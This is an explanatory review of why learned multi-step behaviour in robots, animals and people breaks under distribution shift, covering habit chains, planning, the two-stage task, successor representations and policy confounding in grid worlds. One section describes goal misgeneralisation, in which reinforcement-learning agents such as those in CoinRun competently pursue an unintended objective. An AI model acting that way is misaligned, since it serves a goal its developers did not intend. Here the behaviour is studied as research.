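# Brittleness of learned multi-step behaviour under distribution shift

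## What a chain of habits is, and how it differs from a plan

Brittleness under distribution shift is the tendency of a learned behaviour to break down when conditions differ from those in which an agent learned it. The agent may be a rat, a person, a robot arm or a computer program. Multi-step tasks are especially vulnerable because each step relies on the result of the one before. Even if an agent has completed such a task thousands of times, how it gets from one step to the next becomes apparent only when something goes missing partway through.

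Putting a mug on a shelf takes four steps: move the hand to the mug, close the fingers round it, carry it to the shelf, and let go. An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. In robots this is often a neural network. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (Morris and Cushman, 2019) formally defines a policy as a function that gives the probability of each action in each state. If a robot has practised at one table, with the mug always upright, a mug lying on its side is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent trained in and those it meets later. Each step has an intermediate outcome, the result that the step normally produces and that the next step relies on. Closing the fingers normally leaves the mug in the hand, and carrying makes sense only if the mug is there.

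Any of three structures could produce the arm's behaviour, and under ordinary conditions each would put the mug on the shelf. If the fingers miss the mug and close on air, what the arm does next depends on which structure it has.

### Three structures behind the same success

An open-loop sequence is a series of actions that an agent carries out in a fixed order without checking the result of each one. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, proposed that habits take this form. In their example, a person compares two restaurants and chooses the one across the road. That choice triggers a ready-made sequence of walking to the crossing point, looking left and crossing. The person starts deliberating again at the menu. The editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* gives the example of a regular tea drinker, for whom getting the teabag,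 adding hot water and pouring have become the single action of making tea. A robot arm that works this way would still move to the shelf and open its hand there after failing to grasp an object.

The opposite of open-loop control is closed-loop control, in which the agent chooses each action from a fresh observation of the current state. A system can be closed-loop in one respect and open-loop in another. The grasping policy in *Towards Space-Based Environmentally-Adaptive Grasping* (2026) receives camera information only at the start of an episode, so it cannot correct for a misjudged position or an unlucky contact. *VLCP* (Naouali, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the word "open-loop" to a robot program that a vision-language model writes once, before the arm moves. The program's logic stays fixed, but it still reads the joint and object positions at every step.

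In a habit chain, the cue that one response normally produces sets off the next response. The hand beside the mug sets off closing, the mug in the hand sets off carrying, and arrival at the shelf sets off letting go. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, explain slips of action as feedback from one response starting the next, whatever the first achieved. By feedback they mean the feel of the movement itself, but what happens after a missed grasp depends on the type of cue. If the feel of closing fingers is the cue for carrying, the chain continues with an empty hand and looks exactly like an open-loop sequence. If the cue is the sight of a mug in the hand, as it may well be for a robot that works from camera images, carrying does not start, and whatever cue is present sets off its own response instead.

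A chain can be told from a fixed sequence by when its responses occur. Dezfouli and Balleine point out that a response that depends only on a stimulus should follow that stimulus wherever it appears, whereas an element of a sequence should appear only once the sequence is under way. If someone places the mug directly in the robot's hand, a habit chain carries it to the shelf, while an open-loop sequence reaches for the table first.

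Planning means choosing actions by predicting and comparing the outcomes of alternatives. It needs a world model, an internal representation of how states change when the agent acts. Morris and Cushman set out the contrast with habit in two formulas. A planner computes the value Q of an action a in a state s from what it has learned about transitions (T) and rewards (R):

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · [R(s, a, s′) + max Q(s′, a′)]

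Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to the state s′, the sum runs over all the states that could follow, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Model-free reinforcement learning does without T. The agent learns from reward which actions pay off, and in the standard version, Q-learning, it stores a value for each action and corrects it after the event:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

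where r is the reward received and α sets the speed of learning. In Morris and Cushman's example, a model-based driver has learned that a left turn leads to Cedar Street and that Cedar Street is the fastest way to work. A model-free driver has learned only that the left turn is good.

Q-learning corrects values only for states the agent has visited, so for a tipped mug the learner has either no useful value or one that its network extrapolates from upright mugs. A planner can compute a value for a tipped mug when it encounters one, provided T covers tipped mugs. Morris and Cushman allow for a spectrum of algorithms between these two extremes, and a network that learns only from reward could in principle come to make predictions internally.

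If its hand is empty, a planner predicts that carrying will put nothing on the shelf, so it searches for actions that will get the mug there, such as grasping again, taking the handle, or standing the mug up first. To do this, it must observe that the grasp missed. An agent that computes a plan once and then executes it without checking the results is following an open-loop sequence. The planner also needs a model that is right about the new state. If its model contains no failed grasps or tipped mugs, it may do no better than a habit. Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues (2023), in *Navigation through the complex world*, note that stored responses can send an animal down a blocked path, but they add that planning depends on an adequate understanding of the task. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with agents that set themselves intermediate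 targets and may favour targets they cannot reach.

An agent can also combine habits and plans. In Dezfouli and Balleine's account, a planner selects a habit, which then runs by itself. Mugan and colleagues expect an agent that plans with ready-made chunks of action to look very similar, from the outside, to one that selects the same chunks by habit.

### Why a second attempt is not yet a plan

Suppose the fingers miss and the mug stays upright where it was. The hand is now beside an upright mug, as it normally is at the end of step one, so the habit chain produces step two and the fingers close again. The chain responds to the present scene as it did the first time, which requires no record of the miss and no prediction about the next attempt. An onlooker would still say that the robot noticed its mistake and revised its plan. Regrasping of this sort has appeared without anyone programming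 it, for example in the camera-guided arm of *QT-Opt* (2018) and in the soft-bodied robot of *Zero-shot Whole-Body Manipulation with a Large-Scale Soft Robotic Torso* (2025).

A habit chain can be much more reliable than an open-loop sequence without any planning, because it can retry a failed step. Suppose a grasp succeeds 90% of the time and the other steps never fail. The open-loop sequence gets one attempt, so it succeeds 90% of the time. A habit chain with up to three independent attempts fails only if all three miss, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so it succeeds 99.9% of the time. The gap widens as the task gets longer. If all four steps had a success rate of 90%, the open-loop sequence would finish about 66% of the time, and a chain with up to three independent attempts at each step would finish about 99.6% of the time.

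Some misses may tip the mug into a position that never occurred in training. The familiar cue is then gone, and the retry may not start. If a share q of the misses leaves the mug in a familiar position, and no retry follows the others, the probability of success within three attempts is 0.9 × [1 + 0.1q + (0.1q)²]. That gives 99.9% when q is 1, about 94.7% when q is one half, and 90% when q is 0, which is the ceiling of the open-loop sequence. The same policy can therefore look robust or brittle depending on how its failures change the scene. Training on successes alone makes the problem worse. *FoRe* (2026) notes that successful demonstrations offer little guidance for retries after a failed grasp, and it adds practice from scenes that imitate the aftermath of a miss.

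The assumption that attempts are independent is also doubtful. If the policy is deterministic and a miss changes nothing, the robot will repeat the same movement and miss the mug again. The vision-only policy in *When Does Touch Matter?* (2026) came close to this in a cluttered scene, where it repeatedly touched the target and lifted without it. *Dr. Grasp-RL* (Xu, Sun and Zou, 2026) provides figures for a rough check. It used model-free reinforcement learning to train a simulated arm and hand, with a plain feedforward network and no planner, and recorded on which attempt each success came. On objects absent from training, about 79% of episodes succeeded at the first attempt. If attempts were independent, about 99% would have succeeded within three, but only about 89% did. When the first attempt did not succeed, the second did in only about 37% of episodes. Part of the shortfall arises because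 some misses end the episode and some objects are hard to grasp on every attempt. Retries still accounted for about 13 percentage points of the overall 92% success rate.

A second attempt that differs from the first in a way that fits the failure would be better evidence of replanning. Naouali and colleagues' full system, for example, queries the vision-language model again at regular intervals and lets it rewrite the control program. After one miss, the model wrote that the gripper had closed before the hand was low enough, and the new program sent the hand lower. Over 57 simulated tasks, with one episode each, this version succeeded in 35.1% of episodes, compared with 3.5% for the version that wrote its program once. The comparison supports revising the program during the task. It is weaker evidence that revising works better than plain retrying, because a program written once could itself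 contain a retry loop, and the experiment did not test a version built to do so.

An agent that fails to adapt may still be a planner. Balleine and Dezfouli object to inferring habit from a failed test of planning, because a confused or forgetful planner would fail the same test. Simulations by Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed that model-free strategies can also look model-based in the two-stage choice task that psychologists use to tell them apart. To address this, the experiment in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* occasionally reversed which action usually led to which second-stage state.

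### Four kinds of shift

It also matters where the disturbance enters, since a structure that survives one kind of shift can fail under another.

When the start changes, the scene is different before the first action, perhaps because the mug is at the other end of the table or the table is unfamiliar. An open-loop sequence still reaches for the mug's old position. A habit chain works to the extent that the new scene has cues like those in training. The instruction is also part of the starting scene. Naouali and colleagues reworded "pick up [the object] and place it in the basket" as "put [the object] in the basket", which left the task unchanged. The success rate of VLA-0, a robot policy trained on demonstrations, fell from 96% to 0% for butter but did not fall for ketchup. The researchers ran only ten trials per object with the new wording, but the drop for butter is hard to attribute to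 chance.

A failed step occurs when a task begins normally but an intermediate outcome does not follow. The standard example is a missed grasp. The agent then needs to recover, which means completing the task after one of its steps has gone wrong.

In a forced detour, something blocks the agent's usual route or pushes the agent off it, as when someone moves the arm aside halfway to the shelf. The goal stays the same, and no step has to fail. The agent then has to act from off-trajectory states, which are possible in the training environment but which it hardly ever reaches by its own behaviour. A policy can make no mistakes along its usual path and still have learned almost nothing about how to act from these states.

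A change of task alters either the goal, as when the mug now belongs in the sink, or the rules that connect actions with results. Psychologists have long tested animals with this kind of shift. In the classic version, which Mugan and colleagues describe, experimenters pair a food with an injection that makes the animal ill. Extensively trained animals often keep performing the action that used to earn the food. A planner can adjust as soon as its estimate of the reward changes, whereas stored action values change only with new experience.

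### Failing at the task, and succeeding at a different one

An agent can also score poorly after a shift when its skills are intact. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish failures of capability, in which the agent does nothing sensible in the new situation, from goal misgeneralisation, in which it acts competently toward the wrong objective. They trained agents on a video game, CoinRun, with the coin always at the far right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents still got past the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin. Formally, they define goal misgeneralisation as occurring when the reward is low in the new environment and the agent's path is more probable under a mixture of goal-seeking agents than under a mixture of arbitrary policies. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training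 levels greatly reduced the problem. Goal misgeneralisation now has its own literature, including *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests more than 100 ways of training an agent, each on more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

A robot might learn to put a mug on a shelf in training where the mug always stands on the left. If a sugar bowl now stands there and the robot neatly shelves it, the robot has misgeneralised its goal. If the robot instead carries an empty hand to the shelf, it has lost the ability to do the task, which is what brittleness means here. An agent has to keep its skills under a shift before it can misdirect them. Langosco and colleagues note that when the training environment is not diverse enough for skills to carry over, reinforcement learning tends to memorise simple action sequences that work there and fail elsewhere.

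The score alone doesn't show whether an agent is competently pursuing the wrong goal or failing to act competently. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates these failures by also scoring each agent against the wrong goal it seems to have learned, and by testing it on levels where the right and wrong goals call for the same behaviour. An agent that does well on both measures is competent but misdirected, while one that does badly on both has the breakdown in competence that this report covers.

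## Action sequences in animals and people

The idea of a habit chain comes from nineteenth-century psychology. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James explained a practised series of movements as a chain of sensations. A learner has to attend to every movement, but after practice only the first one needs a decision. Each movement then produces a sensation, usually in the part of the body that moved but sometimes through the eye or ear, and this sensation triggers the next movement. On James's account, blocking one of the sensations should stop the series at that point.

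Karl Lashley, an American psychologist, argued in *The Problem of Serial Order in Behavior* (1951) that fast sequences cannot rely on the feeling of each movement to trigger the next. In a rapid passage, a pianist starts the next keystroke before the feeling of the last one can reach the brain and set off a response. The order of the strokes must therefore be in place before the passage begins. Typing errors also support his argument, since people sometimes type a letter that belongs later in a word before the keystroke that should have cued it.

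Lashley's argument applies only to sequences performed too quickly for feedback from one step to guide the next. Someone making tea has several seconds between steps, long enough to see that the pot is empty. Experiments are needed to show whether a practised tea maker uses that information.

### The digger wasp

The best-known example of a mindless chain of actions is how the female digger wasp *Sphex* stores food for her larvae. She paralyses a cricket, carries it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she goes in to inspect. Then she comes out and drags the cricket inside. In 1879 the French naturalist Henri Fabre described moving the cricket a few inches away during the inspection. The wasp fetched it back to the entrance and went in to inspect again without it. Fabre did this forty times to the same wasp, and she never pulled the cricket straight in. The philosopher Daniel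 Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is only a routine.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote back to its sources and found that the evidence had always been mixed. Fabre tried the same trick on a second colony of the same species. After two or three repetitions, a wasp there seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it directly into the burrow, and the others eventually did the same. Wasps at another site repeated the inspection every time. The Peckhams found that an American *Sphex* stopped re-inspecting after its prey had been moved several times. A 1931 popular science book reported this in the same paragraph as Fabre's result, but Dean Wooldridge, the engineer from whom Dennett and Hofstadter took the story, left the Peckhams' result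 out of his 1963 retelling. Keijzer also notes that wasps sometimes have practical reasons to inspect again.

Even the forty repetitions are a poor example of an open-loop sequence. A wasp acting blindly would have come out of the burrow and made dragging movements with no cricket, but Fabre's wasp found the displaced cricket and brought it back all forty times. Her behaviour fits a chain in which a cricket at the entrance is the cue for an inspection. She did not skip the inspection even when she had just completed it. The wasps that did skip it must have had something more than a chain with fixed links, although this could be as simple as an inspection response that weakens with repetition. Fabre regarded the routine as instinct, so it is evidence about how a chain can behave but not about how animals learn one.

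### Outcome devaluation

Outcome devaluation tests whether an animal is acting for the sake of a reward by making that reward worthless, for example by pairing food with illness. In *Investigating habits*, Smith and Graybiel (2014) describe an early experiment by Adams, who used lithium chloride, a drug that causes nausea, to devalue a reward that animals had learned to earn by an action such as pressing a lever. When the animals returned to the task, which no longer delivered any reward, those with moderate training responded less, while those trained far more than they needed carried on.

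Experimenters must withhold the reward during the test, because if each press delivered the spoiled food, the animal could learn from the unpleasant result to stop pressing, even if it had never known what the lever was for. Balleine and Dezfouli point out that even extensively trained animals, which keep pressing when no food is delivered, adjust quickly once their presses produce the devalued food.

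Smith and Graybiel report that this persistence also appears after training of ordinary length if rewards become available at varying time intervals, which weakens the link between any single press and the food.

A related test uses a plus-shaped maze. An animal starts in the south arm and learns to turn right for food in the east arm. The experimenter then starts it in the north arm. An animal that has learned where the food is will turn left, as trained rats often do. One that has learned a movement will turn right, as overtrained rats may do. It makes the turn as fluently as before but ends up in the west arm, because a right turn leads to the food only from the south arm.

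Brain recordings suggest that practice packages a sequence of actions into one unit. Smith and Graybiel describe experiments on the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain on which habits depend. In inexperienced rats, groups of neurons there were active throughout a run in a T-shaped maze. As the run became routine, many of them fired mainly at its beginning and end. This pattern faded when the experimenters removed or greatly reduced the rewards, and returned almost completely when they restored them. Yet Smith and Graybiel also switched brain circuits on and off with light, and concluded that the brain monitors and controls habits while they are under way. A packaged sequence may therefore be easier to interrupt than its smooth execution suggests.

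### Flat and hierarchical accounts of habit

Persistence after devaluation does not show what the animal has stored. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues developed the flat account, in which a habit is a single action with a cached value, a stored estimate of how rewarding the action has been. Before every action, an arbitration mechanism sets how much the animal relies on cached values and how much on planning. In one version, it favours whichever estimate is less uncertain. A person crossing the road to a restaurant would go through this arbitration again at the kerb, before looking left.

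In Dezfouli and Balleine's hierarchical account, the planner chooses among single actions and ready-made sequences, and it evaluates each sequence as a whole. A person who crosses a road as one such sequence makes no new decision until they reach the other side.

These accounts make different predictions about how a person responds to an unexpected intermediate outcome. A person relying on cached values would choose the next action using the values stored for the new situation, whereas a person partway through a learned sequence would perform the next action in the sequence regardless of the outcome.

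### The two-stage task

Dezfouli and Balleine adapted a task with an uncertain intermediate step, devised by Daw and colleagues, for 15 people, who each completed 270 trials. A trial began with a black square on the screen and a choice between a left-hand and a right-hand key. The choice brought up one of two slot machines of different colours, say blue and red. The left key produced the blue machine 70% of the time and the red one 30%, and the right key did the reverse. The participant then pressed one of the same two keys to play the machine, which either paid money or did not.

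Each key on each machine gave a reward with a probability of 0.7 or 0.2. On every trial there was a one in seven chance that the computer would reassign these probabilities, so participants had to keep searching for the best option. They knew that the link between first key and machine would stay the same and that the reward probabilities would change.

A person might press left, get the red machine, which usually follows the right key, and win. A planner would then be more likely to press right on the next trial, to reach the red machine again. Someone who simply credits the first key with the win would press left again. The 15 participants did some of both. In a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a choice, a win made people more likely to repeat their first key whichever machine had appeared (coefficient 0.61), and more so when the machine was the one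 that usually followed that key (interaction 0.41).

Daw and colleagues had attributed such a mixture to a combination of planning and cached values. Dezfouli and Balleine showed that stored sequences would also produce it. A person who performs "left, then right" as a single unit and wins will credit that unit, whichever machine came up in between. Researchers therefore cannot tell the two explanations apart from first choices alone.

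When the machine differs from the one on the previous trial, the second choice can show whether someone is repeating a sequence or deciding afresh. Suppose someone presses left, gets the blue machine, presses right and wins. On the next trial they press left again, but the red machine appears. The win on the blue machine is no reason to prefer the right key on the red one, so someone who decides afresh should show no special tendency to press right, whereas someone who is repeating the sequence "left, then right" will press it anyway.

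Participants tended to repeat the second key specifically when they had won on the previous trial and had also repeated the first key. The interaction between these two conditions had a coefficient of 1.02 (standard error 0.38, p < 0.008). A win did not make people repeat the second key after they had changed the first, as it should have if they had merely carried their opinion of a key over from one machine to the other. The interaction also appeared in separate analyses of trials that followed a common transition and trials that followed a rare one.

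Reaction times supported the same interpretation. When people had won and repeated their first key, they were faster to repeat the second key than to change it. After a loss there was no significant difference, so switching fingers alone did not explain the delay. When the researchers split the data by outcome, first key and speed, people repeated the second key on a different machine only if they had won, pressed the same first key and responded in less than 0.437 seconds.

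Dezfouli and Balleine suggest that on some of the slow trials, the person had started a sequence and then stopped it when the wrong machine appeared. They compare this to laboratory tasks in which people must cancel a movement on a signal, and usually can if the signal comes early enough. On this view, the planner can correct a sequence after an unexpected outcome, but only if it works out the better action before the next keypress. Even when the person fails to use the information about which machine appeared, its appearance still signals that it is time to press.

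The researchers also compared two families of eight mathematical models. The flat models mixed planning with Q-learning, and the hierarchical models planned over two single keys and four two-key sequences. The hierarchical family had an exceedance probability of 0.99, which is the estimated probability that it describes people's choices better than the flat family across the population. This compares the families but does not measure how well either performs. On a scale where zero is random choice, the best hierarchical model scored 0.30 and the best flat model 0.28. Both families also missed some features of the data. For instance, both predicted that after a win and a change of first key, people would repeat the second key about half the time, but people did so less often.

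This experiment provides the best evidence for blind sequences, but it had only 15 participants, so the size of the effects is uncertain. The task also made sequences unusually easy to form, because the same two keys served both stages and always meant the same thing. In earlier versions, people chose between symbols that could appear on either side, so no fixed pair of keypresses could become a routine. Dezfouli and Balleine argue that their account still applies to those versions if choosing a symbol counts as an action. But each machine had its own symbols, so researchers cannot check directly whether people repeat a second choice on the wrong machine.

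### Sequences in rats

Rats can't be told that a task has two stages, so they have to learn this from experience. Balleine and Dezfouli describe an experiment in which rats at first behaved as if the task had only one stage. A rat that pressed left, then right, and earned food would begin the next trial with right, the press that came just before the food. Later in training, the rats instead began with the first press of the successful pair. Over the same period, they also came to use two-press sequences in much the way people do. The rats began to combine actions into sequences as they learned the task's structure, which is evidence against the idea that animals fall back on sequences when they have no model of the task.

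The hierarchical account also offers an explanation of outcome devaluation. With practice, a lever press may become part of a longer sequence in which the rat approaches the lever, presses it, goes to the food tray and returns. If the planner evaluates only the whole sequence, the consequence of a single response inside it does not affect the decision. Devaluing the outcome of the whole sequence should still make the rat perform it less often, and Balleine and Dezfouli cite evidence that it can.

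A more detailed study by Sean Ostlund and colleagues, which Balleine and Dezfouli also describe, compared lever presses that rats followed by going straight to the food tray with isolated presses. After devaluation the rats pressed less overall, but the press-and-approach sequence fell less than the isolated press. It also made up a larger share of presses for the devalued food than for the food that had kept its value. The isolated press was thus the more goal-directed of the two. Balleine and Dezfouli take this as support for their account, but whether it is depends on where the sequence ends. If the food is the outcome of the whole press-and-approach sequence, devaluing it should have reduced the sequence. The persistence makes sense if the food is instead a consequence of the press within a longer routine. Experimenters have to infer these boundaries from behaviour, which leaves some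 room to fit the account to either result.

### Cached values put to the test

The strongest claim of the hierarchical account is that sequences explain all apparently habitual choices in the two-stage task, without any need for cached values. Morris and Cushman found a way to test this. In the usual task, every win ends with the same picture of money. A person who carries out a sequence automatically will learn only that it led to money, whether or not an unusual transition occurred along the way. If each path instead ends in its own recognisable result, a planner can connect the reward with that result and work out which first choice usually leads there. The choices of a planner that uses sequences would then no longer resemble those of a learner with cached values.

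They tested this reasoning by simulating 1,000 agents of each type. In the usual task, both planners with sequences and agents with cached values tended to repeat a rewarded first choice regardless of the transition. When each path had its own end state, this tendency was no longer significant in the planners (p = 0.57) but remained in the agents with cached values.

Morris and Cushman then ran the modified task online and analysed data from 96 people, who each completed 125 trials after some practice. Rewards ranged from −5 to +5 points and drifted separately for each final choice, and the reward screen showed which choice had produced them. People still tended to repeat a rewarded first choice regardless of the transition (coefficient 0.16). Action sequences could no longer explain this tendency. People also showed planning, measured as an interaction between reward and transition (0.29).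 They repeated their second choice in an unexpected state under the conditions that Dezfouli and Balleine had identified (0.11), and their reaction times showed the matching pattern.

The larger sample therefore confirmed that people use action sequences, but it did not support the claim that habits consist entirely of them. This inference assumes that people treated the points as a graded scale. If they had mentally sorted every result into "win" or "loss", the earlier ambiguity would remain, although their choices did vary with the number of points. Morris and Cushman also kept each option on a fixed side of the screen to make sequences as likely as possible to appear.

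Habits based on cached values and habits based on action sequences go wrong at different moments. When the red machine appears unexpectedly, someone with cached values can still play it well, because they have met it many times. They go wrong on the next trial, when they credit the wrong first key. Someone running a sequence goes wrong at the red machine itself, and only this mistake resembles carrying an empty hand to the shelf.

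### The successor representation

The successor representation, an idea that goes back to the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, lies between cached values and a full plan. For every state, the agent stores a forecast of which states it will visit later and how often, separately from its estimate of how rewarding each state is. In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, the forecast is a matrix M. The entry M(s, s′) is the expected number of future visits to state s′ by an agent that starts in s and follows its current policy, with later visits counting for less.

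*Reward Bases* derives the matrix from the ordinary definition of value. Let r list the immediate reward of each state, let T hold the probabilities of moving between states under the present policy, and let γ be a discount factor between 0 and 1. The values V of all the states are then

V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …) r = M r

where I is the identity matrix. If the rewards change, the agent multiplies the stored M by the new r and has correct values at once, without searching through future steps. If the connections between states change, M is out of date. The agent corrects the forecast for a state only by passing through that state again.

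This leads to a test, which *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* sets out. People first see two series of three pictures, each followed by a different reward. Suppose that A, B, C leads to 10 points and D, E, F leads to 1 point. In a second phase every series starts from the middle picture, so nobody sees A or D again. For some trials the experimenter swaps the rewards, so that B, C now leads to 1 point and E, F to 10. For others the experimenter swaps the last pictures, so that B leads to F and its 1 point while E leads to C and its 10. Either way, D has become the better start. People then choose between A and D. Ignoring the discount, the three kinds of learner would assign these values:

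| Learner | A and D after the rewards swap | A and D after the last pictures swap |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 1 and 10 | 1 and 10 |
| Successor representation | 1 and 10 | 10 and 1 |
| Cached values | 10 and 1 | 10 and 1 |

The successor representation fails in the right-hand column because its forecast for A still contains C, and C is still worth 10 points. Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, gave people tests like these and found that they adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions. Neither a perfect planner nor a learner with only cached values would show that difference. A learner with only a successor representation would fail completely when the transitions changed, so any success there must come from another process, such as planning.

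However, a planner that learns new rewards quickly and new transitions slowly would also do worse when transitions change, and this simpler explanation needs to be ruled out. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a planner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions, alongside successor-representation learners, as a comparison for the choices of 130 low-risk drinkers.

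Because M depends on the current policy, blocking a corridor makes it out of date. An animal's stored forecasts still include the rooms beyond the corridor, reached by the old route. The animal could switch immediately to a different reward on its usual path but still have to relearn its way around the obstacle.

### Stored sequences as an aid to planning

Stored sequences can also make planning cheaper. A plan that looks many steps ahead has to consider a number of possibilities that grows exponentially with its length. Éltető and Dayan (2023), in *Habits of Mind*, built a planner that uses its own past sequences to narrow the search. It works by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores possible futures as a branching tree and estimates the worth of each branch by playing out random continuations. Their version scores an action a as

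Q(a) = w/n + c · √(ln N / n) + h · p(a | earlier actions)

where w is the number of simulated successes in n tries of the action, and N is the number of tries from the position before it. The middle term encourages the planner to explore neglected branches. The last term is the contribution of habit, the probability that a itself would follow the actions already in the plan, judging by sequences the planner has used before. The constants c and h set the weight of exploration and of habit. When the next action is predictable enough, the planner can also add several actions to the tree as one step.

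The test was a computer puzzle in which the planner had to fill a silhouette with four blocks. In some silhouettes, two or three of the blocks always appeared in the same arrangement. After 19 practice puzzles, Éltető and Dayan cut the number of positions the planner could examine from 50 to 12, then 8, 5 and 1. On silhouettes with a familiar arrangement, the planner with habits coped better than the same planner without them. On silhouettes without one, both deteriorated to a similar degree, so the habits did no measurable harm.

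The planner checks each stored sequence before using it and discards any that would break the rules of the puzzle. It skips the positions in the middle of a sequence, much as a robot policy that commits to an action chunk makes several moves between observations. Skipping them is safe in this puzzle because blocks stay where they are put. Éltető and Dayan did not simulate a block that slips, and they left tests on people to later work.

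Mittenbühler, Durach and colleagues (2025), in *How Habit Learning Guides Planning*, had people plan routes through a maze and found that they drew on learned habits while planning. Their behaviour closely matched a Bayesian model of how habits should guide the search. *Adaptive integration of model-based and model-free strategies in human reinforcement learning* describes planning influencing habits instead. In a model of people's reaching movements, the model-free component rarely reached the target by itself. With experience, it took over paths that planning had first produced, and people who relied on it more moved faster.

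Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test of habit against present goals, in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*. Sixty people had 600 milliseconds to press whichever of four keys matched a target on a screen. In half of the blocks, the targets followed a repeating sequence of twelve positions, but nobody told the participants this. Occasionally two targets appeared together. One paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and participants knew which positions were better. One of the two targets was always next in the sequence. That target was the better one on congruent trials and the worse one on incongruent trials.

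People used the habit on congruent trials and suppressed it on incongruent ones. Models in which habit grew with the number of repetitions explained the choices better than models with a constant habit. Their behaviour was more flexible than the two-stage task might suggest, since they could override a practised sequence in little more than half a second. However, each person had a lot of practice at this, with about 250 incongruent trials over two days, and the better target was visible before the keypress on every one of those trials.

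## Grid-world agents pushed off their usual path

An agent has a harder task than the people in Wagner and colleagues' experiment when it needs information that appeared several steps earlier. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) built three small grid worlds, simulated boards on which an agent moves one cell at a time, to show how a learner can come to ignore such information. They named the cause policy confounding, which occurs when the agent's own policy creates a correlation that holds only while the agent keeps to its usual path. A revised version of the paper won an award at the first Reinforcement Learning Conference in 2024.

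The main example is the Frozen T-Maze. The agent starts at the left, where it sees a green or purple signal, and must travel right to enter the goal of the same colour at the far end. The reward is +1 for the correct goal, −1 for the wrong goal and −0.1 for every step, so the shortest route is best. The agent observes its location at every step but sees the signal only at the start. Its neural network receives a stack of recent observations, which keeps the signal available as an input as the agent travels.

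Early in training, the agent wanders and needs the signal to choose a goal. Later it settles on one route for each colour, going up and along the top after green, and down and along the bottom after purple. From then on, an agent in the top row must have seen green, so it can choose the goal from its location alone without losing any reward. This works only because the two routes do not overlap. The maze has other shortest paths, and if the routes shared a cell, the agent's location there would not reveal the signal.

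For the test, the researchers put ice in the middle of the maze. An agent that steps on it in the top row slides to the bottom row, and vice versa. After a green signal, the slide puts the agent on its purple route, and if it relies on location alone, it will walk to the purple goal. The agent has often visited the bottom row and often seen the green signal. Only the combination is an off-trajectory state, and the agent could have reached it in the original maze by walking there.

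Suau and colleagues distinguish this failure from one in a new kind of environment. They imagine an office robot that fetches coffee and makes copies. It normally reaches the coffee machine by a corridor. When the corridor is blocked, it has to go through the printer room, and it comes back with a copy instead of coffee because it had previously entered that room only to make copies.

### What a representation can leave out

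In the formal account, a state s is a list of variables. In the T-Maze, the list contains everything the agent has observed and done so far. A state representation Φ keeps some of these variables and drops the others, so that different states can look the same. The representation is Markov if the variables it keeps are enough to predict the reward and the next representation, for every state s and every action a:

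R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a)

Pr(Φ(s′) | s, a) = Pr(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a)

In the T-Maze, the initial signal and the current location together meet this standard. They also form a minimal representation, because the equations no longer hold if either one is removed.

A π-Markov representation has to satisfy the same equations only for the states the agent visits under its policy π and the actions it takes there. This weaker requirement can let the agent drop more variables. If its policy is never to move, the agent can predict everything without keeping any variables. Under the best policy in the T-Maze, location alone is enough from the first step onward.

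To detect the difference, Suau and colleagues use the do-operator, a notation from the study of causation. The expression do(Φ(s)) means setting the retained variables to certain values by intervention, then considering every state with those values, including states the policy never visits. A policy confounds a representation if this changes the reward or the probabilities of what comes next. At the green goal, leaving aside the cost of each step, the two calculations are:

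R^π(location = green goal) = +1

R^π(do(location = green goal)) = +1 after a green signal, −1 after a purple signal

An agent following the best policy reaches the green goal only after a green signal, so the first reward is always +1. An intervention could also put an agent at the green goal after a purple signal, and the agent's location would be the same in both cases.

Their Theorem 1 states that if a π-Markov representation uses only a proper subset of the variables in a minimal Markov representation, the policy confounds it. The proof is by contradiction. If the smaller representation were not confounded, its predictions would hold for every state with the same retained values, whether or not the policy visits that state. The representation would then be fully Markov, but no proper subset of a minimal Markov representation's variables can be.

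The theorem does not establish whether a learner will end up with the smaller representation. Both representations allow the same reward along the usual path, so the agent gets no extra reward for keeping the signal. An agent that stores a separate value for every state in a table would still not merge the states, but a neural network can merge them by ignoring an input. Suau and colleagues suggest that a network may forget a variable's importance once nearly all its training data come from one policy.

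Confounding can also lead an agent to rely on a variable that is irrelevant to the task. In another example, the agent always starts in the same cell and takes the same actions, so it can infer its position from a clock. A policy that reads only the clock would in effect be an open-loop sequence of actions. Suau and colleagues cite earlier work on Atari games in which memorised action sequences scored well because the games always started and unfolded in the same way.

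### Three mazes and two learning methods

The second environment, Key2Door, is a corridor with a key near one end and a door at the other. The agent has to collect the key before it opens the door. It observes only its current location, so it must remember whether it has passed the key. In training, it always starts near the key, so it has the key by the time it approaches the door. In the test, it starts without the key, next to the last cell. An agent that relies on location goes straight to the door, much as the robot arm with a habit chain might carry an empty hand to the shelf.

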